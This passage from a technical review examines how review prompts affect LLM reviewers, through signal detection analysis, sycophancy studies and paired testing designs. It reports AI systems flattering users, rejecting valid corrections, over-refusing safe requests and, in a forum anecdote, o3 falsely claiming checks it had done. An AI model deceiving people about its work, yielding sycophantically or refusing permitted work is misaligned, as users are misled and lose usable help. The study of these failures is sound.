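Conference participants noticed the same tendency. In 5,834 survey responses, they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But they also rated the AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). In written comments, the most common complaint specific to the trial was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. The respondents had chosen to take part and knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions may not be typical.

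### Specialised sceptics

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which five sceptical personas look for limitations that a paper's authors have not acknowledged. The personas cover scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each prompt combines a short role description with a list of faults to look for. The methodology sceptic, for example, looks for rival methods that the authors tuned less carefully than their own, and for test data that overlaps with training data.

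All five prompts share instructions that guard against over-correction. They tell the model to be "rigorous but fair", to base every concern on the text, and to leave the evidence blank if it finds no concrete problem. The model then argues with itself in four steps:

1. The sceptic raises one concern and quotes the paper.
2. An advocate replies on the authors' behalf.
3. The sceptic sharpens the concern or withdraws it.
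4. A moderator decides whether the concern is valid and may request up to two more specific ones.

Finally, a panel prompt has the model review each surviving concern from all five perspectives. The model can merge the concern with another, change its category or lower its severity.

The theory sceptic conceded that it had nothing to object to in an audio paper with no formal proofs. About 14% of all concerns ended in a concession like this or failed against the advocate's reply. By contrast, the panel rejected only 2 of 908 concerns.

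The researchers tested the system on 100 papers, comparing its concerns with weaknesses that human reviewers or later papers had pointed out. Coverage is the share of those weaknesses that appear among a system's first ten concerns, and precision is the share of its concerns that match one of those weaknesses.

| System | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One plain request for limitations | 18.6% | 14.4% |
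| One expert sceptic reasoning step by step | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| One general sceptic with debate and panel | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| Five sceptics with debate | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Five sceptics with debate and panel | 36.1% | 40.3% |

The headline improvements over the single expert sceptic are relative: 79% in precision (17.8 percentage points) and 11% in coverage (3.5 points). The measured precision is a lower bound, because a valid concern counts as incorrect if nobody had raised it before.

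The five specialised sceptics had better coverage than one general sceptic, but much of the difference may simply reflect that they could produce fifteen concerns per paper, while the general sceptic could produce at most three. The rise in precision from 24.0% to 40.3% is better evidence for specialisation. But the specialised prompts differ in both their roles and their lists of faults, so the role names may contribute little.

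Assigning a role to each topic also determines what the system criticises. Fairness accounted for 18.5% of the system's concerns but only 0.9% of the known weaknesses. The researchers argue, plausibly, that human reviewers neglect fairness, but a system with a permanent fairness sceptic will tend to raise such concerns whether or not fairness is a serious problem in the paper. Someone designing a review prompt should choose sceptics that suit the document and allow each one to report no concerns.

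The system was also limited to the first 12,000 characters or so of each paper, about 2,000 words. A model that sees only part of a paper may report that an experiment is missing when it is on a later page. A prompt for long documents should state which parts the model has received and forbid claims about the rest.

The prompts required the sceptics to quote the paper and told them never to invent a quotation, but only 62% of the full system's quotations appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78% for the single expert sceptic. The researchers attribute the difference to paraphrases that combine several passages. For long documents, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts before it starts the task. A simple program can then search the document for each quotation, as SKEPTHICAL does for some of its numerical findings, and discard any finding whose quotation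 is missing.

### Instructions to report only serious problems

Complaints about trivial criticism make it tempting to add "Report only serious problems" to a review prompt. This is common sense in code review, where a programmer may not want twenty remarks about variable names. But the instruction makes the model decide what to report as well as what is wrong, and it can make either decision badly:

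*p*(serious problem reported) = *p*(found) × *p*(judged serious | found)

In an invented example, a model finds 80% of the serious bugs but reports only the 75% of those that it judges to be serious, so its review includes 60% of the serious bugs. The user sees a short, confident review and cannot tell whether the model missed the other bugs or found them and left them out.

The AAAI-26 system lost findings in a similar way, though its prompts may not have set any such threshold. Its significance stage identified 82 of the 154 planted errors of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 69, so it left out at least 13 that the system had found.

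The risk may be greater with models that take instructions literally, because they might leave out any bug whose seriousness is in doubt. Anthropic lists literal instruction following as a topic in its prompting guides for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the review studies tested whether literal models leave out more bugs, so a developer would need to compare the bugs reported with and without the threshold.

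A safer design separates finding problems from selecting them. SKEPTHICAL's general reviewers, for example, list major, minor and very minor issues separately. A code review prompt could say:

> Report every bug you can support with specific lines of code. For each one, state what would go wrong, how serious that would be and how sure you are. Leave out style issues.

The software can then show the programmer only the serious bugs and keep the others available. The ban on remarks about style removes those comments without asking the model to estimate how serious each bug is. If the programmer later finds that an important bug was hidden, the developer can lower the threshold without running the review again.

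## When does an instruction to be critical make judgement worse?

An instruction to be critical can make a model object more often without making it better at telling flawed claims from sound ones. It then catches more flaws only because it also rejects more sound claims. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the claims are sound and how much harm a false objection does. In several experiments, attempts to reduce sycophancy also made models reject valid corrections or retreat from correct answers.

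### Threshold and discrimination

In a hypothetical example, a model reviews 100 claims, of which 50 are flawed and 50 are sound. By default, it flags 20 of the flawed claims and 2 of the sound ones. When the prompt tells it to be harsh, it flags 40 flawed claims and 22 sound ones. The share of flawed claims it catches doubles from 40% to 80%, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from 91% (20/22) to 65% (40/62).

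Signal detection theory, a statistical method from the study of perception, separates two possible causes. It assumes that the model gives every claim a suspicion score and flags the claims that score above a threshold. The scores of flawed and sound claims form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. Lowering the threshold adds flags of both kinds, while better discrimination moves the curves apart. The discrimination index *d*′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

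*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-positive rate, here the share of sound claims that the model flags. The function *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0. For the example,

default: *d*′ = *z*(0.40) − *z*(0.04) = −0.25 − (−1.75) = 1.50

harsh prompt: *d*′ = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.44) = 0.84 − (−0.15) = 0.99

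A second index gives the position of the threshold:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The model is biased against objecting if *c* is positive and towards objecting if *c* is negative. The table includes two other ways the model could have reached 40 detections.

| Case | Flawed claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Correct flags | Claims judged correctly | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
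| Default | 20 | 2 | 91% | 68 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Harsh prompt | 40 | 22 | 65% | 68 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Lower threshold only | 40 | 13 | 75% | 77 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Better discrimination | 40 | 2 | 95% | 88 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Overall accuracy is 68% under both the default and the harsh prompt, so it doesn't show the change. A lower threshold alone would have raised accuracy to 77%, because the default reviewer was too reluctant to object. The harsh prompt also weakened discrimination, which accounts for about nine of the 22 false objections. In a real test with so few claims, a fall in *d*′ of this size could be due to chance. It could also appear without any loss of discrimination if the two curves had different spreads.

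The result also depends on how many of the claims are flawed. In a better report, with 10 flawed claims and 90 sound ones, the same rates would give about 4 correct and 4 false flags by default. The harsh prompt would give 8 correct flags and about 40 false ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct.

### What prompts usually change

The most direct evidence on prompts concerns refusals, not criticism. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports a test of 13 models on safe and unsafe requests, where *H* is the share of unsafe requests refused and *F* is the share of safe ones refused. The average response bias, *c*, was 0.55 under system prompts that prioritised answering and 0.30 under those that prioritised refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for every model. For a model with a discriminability, *d*′, of 2.4, that shift would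 raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on *d*′. Models averaged a *d*′ of 2.25 when told to answer only if the evidence supported it, and 2.46 under prompts that put answering first. More explicit wording made models refuse more often but did not reliably improve discrimination. The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered only about 30 different requests each, so the results are stronger evidence about the ten open models.

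Telling a model how common something is also moves the threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of them did. In many comparisons the models gave nearly the same answer to every text, so the threshold could hardly move. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, stating the higher figure always shifted the threshold reliably, but *d*′ changed reliably in only three. A prompt that warns a reviewer that most such reports contain serious errors will probably produce more objections, both correct and mistaken.

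Moving the threshold can still be useful. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how models decide whether to act. On one test of when to use a tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini had nearly the same accuracy, 65% and 64%. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The researchers then trained several models to act more readily, which raised accuracy in those that had been too reluctant and lowered it in those that had been too ready. A harsher review prompt should likewise help a reviewer that objects too little and harm one that already objects too much.

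Dong and colleagues also found that some of the models' apparent reluctance to act was just a bias towards answering "No". When they reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, most of the reluctance disappeared in four of the 16 models. A developer who asks a model "Is this claim flawed?" could therefore also ask "Is this claim sound?" and compare the answers.

To better tell correct claims from incorrect ones, the model has to learn something about each claim, for example by recalculating a percentage. This may be why the long prompt in Zubeldia and colleagues' test doubled Claude Code's detection rate in astrophysics without raising the share of false flags.

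### Models that reject valid corrections

A reviewer also has to decide when to withdraw an objection. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguished two reasons a model might change its answer. After the model answered a question, a user either suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. Abandoning a right answer because of the user's suggestion is unsupported yielding, and correcting a wrong answer after reading the note is rational updating.

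The researchers trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist pressure, using examples from four sets of questions. The models yielded less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to accept the note in at least one of the two forms tested. Some of these losses were small, but on a fact-checking set, Llama 3.1 8B yielded less often by 33 points and accepted the note less often by about 50. The same model improved on both measures with questions about little-known people and things, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept the note reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

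Even before this training, the models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their wrong answers when the user presented the note as a personal opinion, starting with "I think", than when it appeared as a reference note. Models may likewise give less weight to good data when it comes from an author replying to a review.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained against sycophancy still accept valid corrections. For 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, a user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. The table compares four methods on Qwen2.5 7B. Its middle column gives accuracy when the user suggested something false. With no treatment,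 that accuracy was 11.5%.

| Method | Accuracy despite a false suggestion | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the researchers' method | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning made the model reject more suggestions of both kinds than the step-by-step prompt did, as would happen if only its threshold had changed. SMART, which rewards each reasoning step that makes the right answer more certain, did better on both measures, so it improved discrimination. One weakness of the test is that the user gave no evidence for the correction, so a careful model could reasonably have refused some of the suggestions that the researchers counted as valid.

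### Correct answers that become uncertain

Both of those studies changed the models' weights. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tested an instruction in the prompt. They asked Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The prompt included a user's belief about the answer, and this belief was right in half the cases. In one condition, the prompt also included an instruction not to agree with the user unless the facts supported the user's view.

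When the user was wrong and reasoning was turned off, the instruction changed 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's to "Uncertain". Far fewer of Qwen's correct answers changed this way. The table shows the overall percentages before and after adding the instruction.

| Model | User's belief | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reasoning off | Wrong | 47.4 → 47.3 | 22.1 → 15.8 | 30.5 → 36.9 |
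| DeepSeek, reasoning off | Right | 48.1 → 44.8 | 22.6 → 16.3 | 29.3 → 38.8 |
| Doubao, reasoning off | Wrong | 42.1 → 37.8 | 21.6 → 12.3 | 36.3 → 50.0 |
| Doubao, reasoning off | Right | 52.7 → 42.5 | 15.5 → 10.2 | 31.8 → 47.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | Wrong | 56.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 33.5 | 2.5 → 3.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | Right | 71.0 → 64.4 | 25.7 → 31.3 | 3.4 → 4.4 |

Qwen's results show why a test needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong. The instruction made the model 7 points more accurate when the user was wrong but almost 7 points less accurate when the user was right, so a test with only wrong users would suggest an improvement. Averaged over both, accuracy barely changed, from 63.6% to 63.9%. The instruction reduced the user's influence whether the user was right or wrong, without improving the model's judgement.

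Doubao's more frequent use of "uncertain" had some benefit. When the user was wrong, the share of its definite answers that were correct rose from 66% to 75%. Some of the correct answers it gave up may also have been lucky guesses, since the questions had only two possible answers. But in a review, a model that marks about half the claims "uncertain" is of little use, because the reader still has to check them.

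Unlike the ordinary prompt, the anti-sycophancy prompt also defined when to answer "Uncertain", for example when the model lacked confidence or reliable information. That definition could have caused much of the shift. Wang and colleagues saw a similar but much larger rise in "insufficient information" answers when they told models to use only evidence that applied.

### Instructions that also discount good sources

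In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models agree with a user's false claim largely because they give too much weight to information in the context. This could explain why an instruction about the user affects how a model treats evidence in general. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 difficult multiple-choice questions with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if they were agreeing to please the user.

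Claude Opus 5 resisted both users and reliable sources more than Claude Sonnet 5 did. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of a reliable source's. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's and 98% of the reliable source's. Claude Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored many corrections it should have accepted.

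The researchers then tried two system prompts against sycophancy. The reflective prompt told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and to point out problems gently. The assertive prompt told it to put truth above approval, treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not back down merely because the user pushed back. Both prompts mentioned only the user, but they reduced the models' acceptance of claims from reliable sources as well as their sycophancy. In the four commercial models, the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

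The prompts also affected answers to neutral questions, in which the user made no claim. The table gives results for two small open models. The first column of figures shows the share of answers the models changed under the user's influence, and the other two show accuracy on neutral questions.

| Model and prompt | Gave way to the user | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no prompt | 57.4% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
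| Llama 3.1 8B, reflective | 21.8% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assertive | 43.2% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no prompt | 51.3% | 67.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reflective | 48.3% | 57.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assertive | 43.6% | 52.4% | 20.4% |

The gentler prompt worked much better on Llama but lowered its accuracy by over 20 points on both sets of neutral questions. On Qwen, it did little to reduce sycophancy and still lowered accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder set, hardly changed in either model, so some of the losses may come from how the models worded their answers. Larger models may not have this problem, but developers should still include neutral questions in any test.

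Neither prompt helped much when the user gave an argument for the wrong answer. Llama gave in to the user in 89.7% of these cases without a prompt, 79.2% with the reflective prompt and 89.5% with the assertive prompt. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because authors usually defend their work with arguments.

Turning a user's statement into a question, as Dubois and colleagues did, should leave the model's treatment of other sources alone, but it cannot help once the author has replied to a specific objection. For that case, a prompt could use the same standard for everyone:

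> Judge every claim by the evidence for it, whoever makes it. Withdraw an objection if someone gives new evidence or shows that your reasoning was wrong, and say what changed your mind. Do not withdraw it just because someone repeats the claim or disagrees without giving a reason.

None of these studies tested such wording, but asking the model to name the new evidence at least lets a reader check whether there was any.

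### Does room to reason remove the trade-off?

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) argues that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut replies short. Four open models of up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then expressed doubt without giving a reason. The models could write either a short reply or one of up to 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer.

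With 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The same challenge that had lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points now raised it by 5.7. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *r* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *k*

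The challenge therefore helps when *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *k*). For Qwen3 4B, that limit is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%, and its accuracy of 66% was below it. A model that is right 90% of the time would gain only if *r* were more than nine times *k*, so the same challenge is riskier for a more accurate reviewer.

Lee also looked in the models' activations for a shared cause of correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. With short replies, a signal that distinguished the wrong answers a model corrected from those it kept also helped to predict which right answers it would abandon, but this was no longer true with long replies. This suggests that a model without room to reason has one general tendency to change its answer, and that reasoning separates good changes from bad ones.

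The result is encouraging for reviewers that reason at length, but it concerns challenges from users, not instructions to be critical. Lee tested only one system prompt, and only with short replies. The prompt told Qwen3 4B not to change its answer without a reason, and it had no measurable effect. In the study by Liu and colleagues, fewer correct answers became uncertain when the model reasoned, but the instruction still lowered Doubao's accuracy by about 4 points, whether the user was right or wrong. Reasoning appears to reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

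### Performative criticism

A model told to be critical can also respond by sounding critical. The evidence for this is anecdotal, from a 2025 online forum, with no controlled comparison. One user added a system prompt to make Claude more critical, and Claude began reporting plainly true statements from websites with warnings to be wary of them, for reasons that were obviously wrong. When the same user asked for the biblical story of Balaam, Claude told it and then cautioned that the talking donkey was hard to believe, but raised no such doubt about the angels, prophecy or curses.

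In both cases, the instruction produced the objection, regardless of the claim's quality. Such objections lower *d*′ because they are as likely to target sound claims as flawed ones. The Balaam case is also a failure of scope, since the user wanted a story, not an assessment. Stating the instruction's scope might have prevented it, and allowing the model to write "none found" might have prevented the forced doubts about true statements.

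Another forum user gave o3 a long prompt that demanded triple verification and repeated attempts to disprove its own conclusions. On some mathematical tasks, the answers did not improve, but the model added false statements that it had checked more thoroughly. The user concluded that asking for criticism in the message itself works better, for example by writing "sanity-check those ideas". This experience does not show that system prompts fail in general, and another participant replied that one can keep revising a prompt until such errors stop. But the false reports of checks are another reason to ask for visible results, such as the recalculated figure.

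### How users rate a more objective assistant

Developers often judge a prompt by how much users like the result, which can lead them to reject one that makes the model usefully critical. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an "objective" persona for GPT-5.4 mini with two sycophantic personas and with no persona. The objective prompt told the model to correct mistakes directly, point out flawed assumptions without being asked, change its position only for a genuine reason, and be respectful without unnecessary praise.

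In a test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% with the objective persona, 59.6% without a persona and 8.7% with the more sycophantic persona. All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on questions without pressure, so the objective persona did not make the model more knowledgeable. The first test also doesn't show that the persona made the model better at telling valid corrections from invalid ones, because the user never offered a valid correction. A model that refused every change would also have done well.

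A test of the model's feedback gives better evidence of improved judgement. The model assessed the same piece of work with and without a statement that the user really liked it. When one assessment was more positive than the other, it was the one made with the statement 94.7% of the time without a persona and 65.2% of the time with the objective persona. If the user's opinion had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

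Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. After adjusting for differences between participants, the objective persona scored lower on five-point scales than the model without a persona, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the model without one, perhaps because that model already agreed with people so often. Participants also lost confidence in their opinion more often after talking to the objective persona (in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6%), though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

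In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback. Those whose assistant had the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those whose assistant had no persona. Another model scored the final emails, and the scores did not differ significantly. Neither these results nor the low ratings in the discussions show whether the objective persona was more or less useful.

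The cause of the low ratings is also unclear, because the prompt changed both how often the model disagreed and how warm its tone was. If tone was responsible, a developer could keep the objections and soften their wording. If people disliked the disagreement itself, softer wording would help less, and a developer who kept revising the prompt to raise the model's ratings could bring the sycophancy back.

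## How can one test whether a behavioural section works?

Users' ratings are a poor test of a critical reviewer, so a developer needs documents with known flaws. The model reviews each document with and without the behavioural section, and the developer compares the two reviews of each document. An extended version of this test can show which parts of the section matter, and it should also cover tasks the section is not meant to affect.

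### What researchers claim about system prompts

Published claims cannot replace such a test, because they conflict. *Prompt Governance?* reviews what 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 claim about system prompts and similar standing instructions. It groups the claims under eight goals and finds both supportive and critical claims for each goal. The table shows five of the goals.

| Goal | Supportive claim | Critical claim |
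|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly reduces unsafe output. | Models follow built-in values more reliably than values that users define. |
| Adaptability | Roles and policies fit a model to a new field. | Models stop following rules in long contexts, and the effects of roles may be largely random. |
| Performance | Longer, more specific prompts raise accuracy. | System prompts have no measurable effect on performance. |
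| Stability | Ranking instructions by source keeps behaviour consistent. | Instructions become unstable over several turns. |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks. | Attackers can extract system prompts or use them to attack the model. |

The review collects claims without grading the evidence for them, so it doesn't show that both sides are equally well supported. The two claims in the same row can also both be true, but of different models or tasks. The reviewers conclude that the effects of prompts do not transfer reliably between models, training methods and settings.

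They also criticise policies that treat a prompt's text as evidence of the model's behaviour. For example, US procurement rules let a vendor disclose its system prompt to help show that a model is politically neutral. Similarly, a sensible-looking referee prompt is poor evidence that the model reviews well.

### Comparing results on the same documents

Suppose a developer collects 200 short research reports and plants a serious error in 100 of them that undermines the main conclusion. A result is correct if the model rejects a flawed conclusion for the right reason or accepts a sound one. The sound reports test for over-correction, where the model rejects conclusions it should accept.

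If *y*ᵢ is 1 when the model judges document *i* correctly and 0 when it does not, the effect of the section is

effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*y*ᵢ(with) − *y*ᵢ(without)]

where *n* is the number of documents. The model version, user request and settings must be the same in both conditions.

Pairing the results removes much of the variation in difficulty between documents. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the variance of the average difference as

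variance = [*s*²(with) + *s*²(without) − 2 × covariance] / *n*

where *s*² is the variance of the scores in each condition. If the same documents are hard in both conditions, the covariance is positive and the estimate becomes more precise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on shared questions. The usual formula for unpaired results typically asked for 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

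One run per document is not enough, because the same prompt can give different results each time. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. Over three further runs, the average lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared. The developer should run each prompt at least three times on every document and combine the runs into one result, for example by majority vote. Counting each run as a separate document would make the test look more precise than it is.

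### One result worked through

The table shows invented results for the 200 documents.

| | Correct without the section | Wrong without the section |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the section** | 98 | 30 |
| **Wrong with the section** | 12 | 60 |

The model judges 128 documents correctly with the section and 110 without it, so accuracy rises from 55% to 64%. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the terms "fixes" and "breaks" for the two kinds of change. Here there are 30 fixes and 12 breaks, so the effect is (30 − 12)/200, or 9 percentage points.

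If the section made no difference, a document whose result changed would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 ≈ 7.7

The chi-square formula, which is an approximation, gives a probability of about 0.0055 that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance. The exact calculation, which treats the 42 changes as tosses of a fair coin, gives 0.008. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 changes. The choice can matter even in large tests. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, with 10,042 questions, the two calculations gave 0.049 and 0.054, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05.

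The other 158 documents don't affect the test because the model judged 98 of them correctly and 60 wrongly in both conditions, so they provide no evidence about the direction of the change. Adding 1,000 easy documents that the model always judges correctly would leave χ² at 7.7 but reduce the effect from 9 percentage points to 1.5, because the same 18 extra correct results would be spread over 1,200 documents. The developer should therefore use documents that resemble the real work and report the size of the effect as well as the *p*-value. For the original 200 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 3 to 15 points.

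Treating the two conditions as unrelated groups would give a *p*-value of about 0.07, so the developer might wrongly discard a useful section.

The developer should also count the results for flawed and sound documents separately. Suppose the flawed documents have 26 fixes and 2 breaks, and the sound ones have 4 fixes and 10 breaks. The detection rate has risen by 24 points, but the share of sound documents that the model rejects has also risen, by 6 points. Calculating *d*′ from these rates helps to show whether the model distinguishes flawed documents from sound ones better or just rejects more of both.

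### How many documents?

Kotawala's formula for the number of documents is

*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *δ* is the effect to detect and *σ*² the variance of the differences between paired results. The *z* values set the error rates. With a significance threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the first factor is about 7.85.

In the example, results changed on 21% of the documents, so *σ*² is 0.21 − 0.09², or 0.202. Detecting a 9-point effect requires 7.85 × 0.202/0.09², or about 196 documents, and detecting a 5-point effect requires about 650. Jarmak recommends setting *δ* before the test to the smallest improvement that would change the decision. A test too small to detect that improvement cannot show that the section is useless.

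### Separating the four parts

A positive result for the whole section does not show which part produced it. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a similar problem with an update to an agent's memory that combined a better index of the stored information with two prompt changes. In tests of different combinations, the index raised the score by 0.198, while the prompt changes contributed 0.013 and −0.019, neither distinguishable from zero.

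The referee section has a role, behavioural instructions, a scope statement and a closing repetition. Including or omitting each part gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts, which the developer runs on all 200 documents. Eight pairs of prompts differ only in the role, and its effect is the average difference across them:

role effect = (1/8) × Σ [score(role + other parts) − score(other parts alone)]

The same formula works for the other parts, so each review contributes to all four estimates. But the results need careful reading, because two parts depend on the instructions. Without them, the closing sentence states its demands for the first time instead of repeating them, and "These instructions apply when…" has little to refer to. The developer should therefore measure the effect of repetition only in the eight prompts that contain the instructions.

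Removing a part also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text, so neutral text of equal length, such as a note on how a journal archives its papers, can fill the gap. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used a similar control with financial agents. The estimated probability of the intended persona was 66.5% when the instructions appeared only at the start, 62.7% when regulatory boilerplate was inserted at every step, and 87.3% when the instructions themselves were repeated. The length of the repeated text therefore did not explain the gain from repeating the instructions; its content mattered.

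The fairest way to test part of a behavioural section is to replace it with neutral text rather than delete it, because even neutral text can have some effect. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder against biased reasoning with one of similar length that only asked for a clear, well-formatted answer. Both changed activity inside the model linked to structure and instructions, but only the first substantially increased activity linked to analysis and causal reasoning.

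Each part also needs several wordings, or the test measures only the effect of one particular sentence. Jarmak cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes that kept the meaning typically made accuracy vary by 7.5 percentage points, and by as many as 76 on some tasks. The models were older, so those figures may not hold today. The developer could write three versions of each part, randomly assign one set of versions to each document, and use that set in all 16 prompts. With three runs of each prompt on each document, the test would need 16 × 200 × 3 = 9,600 reviews.

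*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) halved the size of a similar test by running eight of 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of each part could be separated from interactions between pairs of parts. This design suits the referee section less well because, among the four prompts with instructions, the effect of repetition could not be separated from the interaction between role and scope. A better way to shorten the test is to run all eight prompts that contain the instructions, plus one with the role alone and one with only neutral text.

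### When the parts affect each other

Parts that seem harmless separately can work badly together. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and tested all 27 prompts on 164 programming problems. They calculated

interaction = actual score − (baseline score + sum of the separate changes)

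GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. Based on the separate effects of output in JSON (a structured data format), an expert persona and moderate urgency, it should have solved 85.4% with all three combined. It solved 73.2%, an interaction effect of −12.2 points.

The combination was therefore only slightly worse than the plain prompt, but it lost the gains that the format and urgency had produced separately. Some shortfall is natural if two changes help with the same problems, since the model can solve each problem only once. In the GPT-4.1 models, the average interaction was slightly positive. The persona made little difference on average (less than 1.7 points) in any of the four non-reasoning models. Developers should therefore test the complete section as they intend to use it, even if they have already tested its parts.

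Sixteen prompts can be paired in 120 ways, and some pairs will differ significantly by chance. Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's best single-constraint prompt with its worst prompt containing all three constraints and obtained a *p*-value of 0.004. Choosing the extremes after seeing the scores makes such a value look like stronger evidence than it is. The developer should choose the main comparison in advance, usually the full section against neutral text, and treat other differences as ideas for a second test.

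### Measuring movement from the default

Accuracy does not show how far a prompt has moved a model's behaviour. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, propose a steerability index for this. They put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" in the system prompt, then ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. The answers give a profile, which is a probability distribution for how strongly the model shows the trait. The index for movement towards the trait is

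index = [*W*(default, maximum) − *W*(steered, maximum)] / *W*(maximum, minimum)

The maximum is the profile of a model that always answers in favour of the trait, and the minimum is that of a model that always answers against it. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the maximum is 1, the minimum is 0 and a prompt moves the average from 0.30 to 0.55, the index is about 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The index can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the prompt moved the model the wrong way.

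Miehling and colleagues tested six models on 32 traits. A single statement in the prompt moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait or 0.56 away from it, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for IBM's Granite 7B. More statements usually increased the effect, but it levelled off sooner in the more advanced models, and in some models an extra statement reduced it.

The index depends on the model's default score. A model already at 0.90 can move only 0.10 towards the trait, however well the prompt works, so a developer should report the default score alongside the index. The tests also used yes-or-no answers in single exchanges, and a model may say that it would challenge weak evidence but not do so in a review.

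### Missing the target and causing side effects

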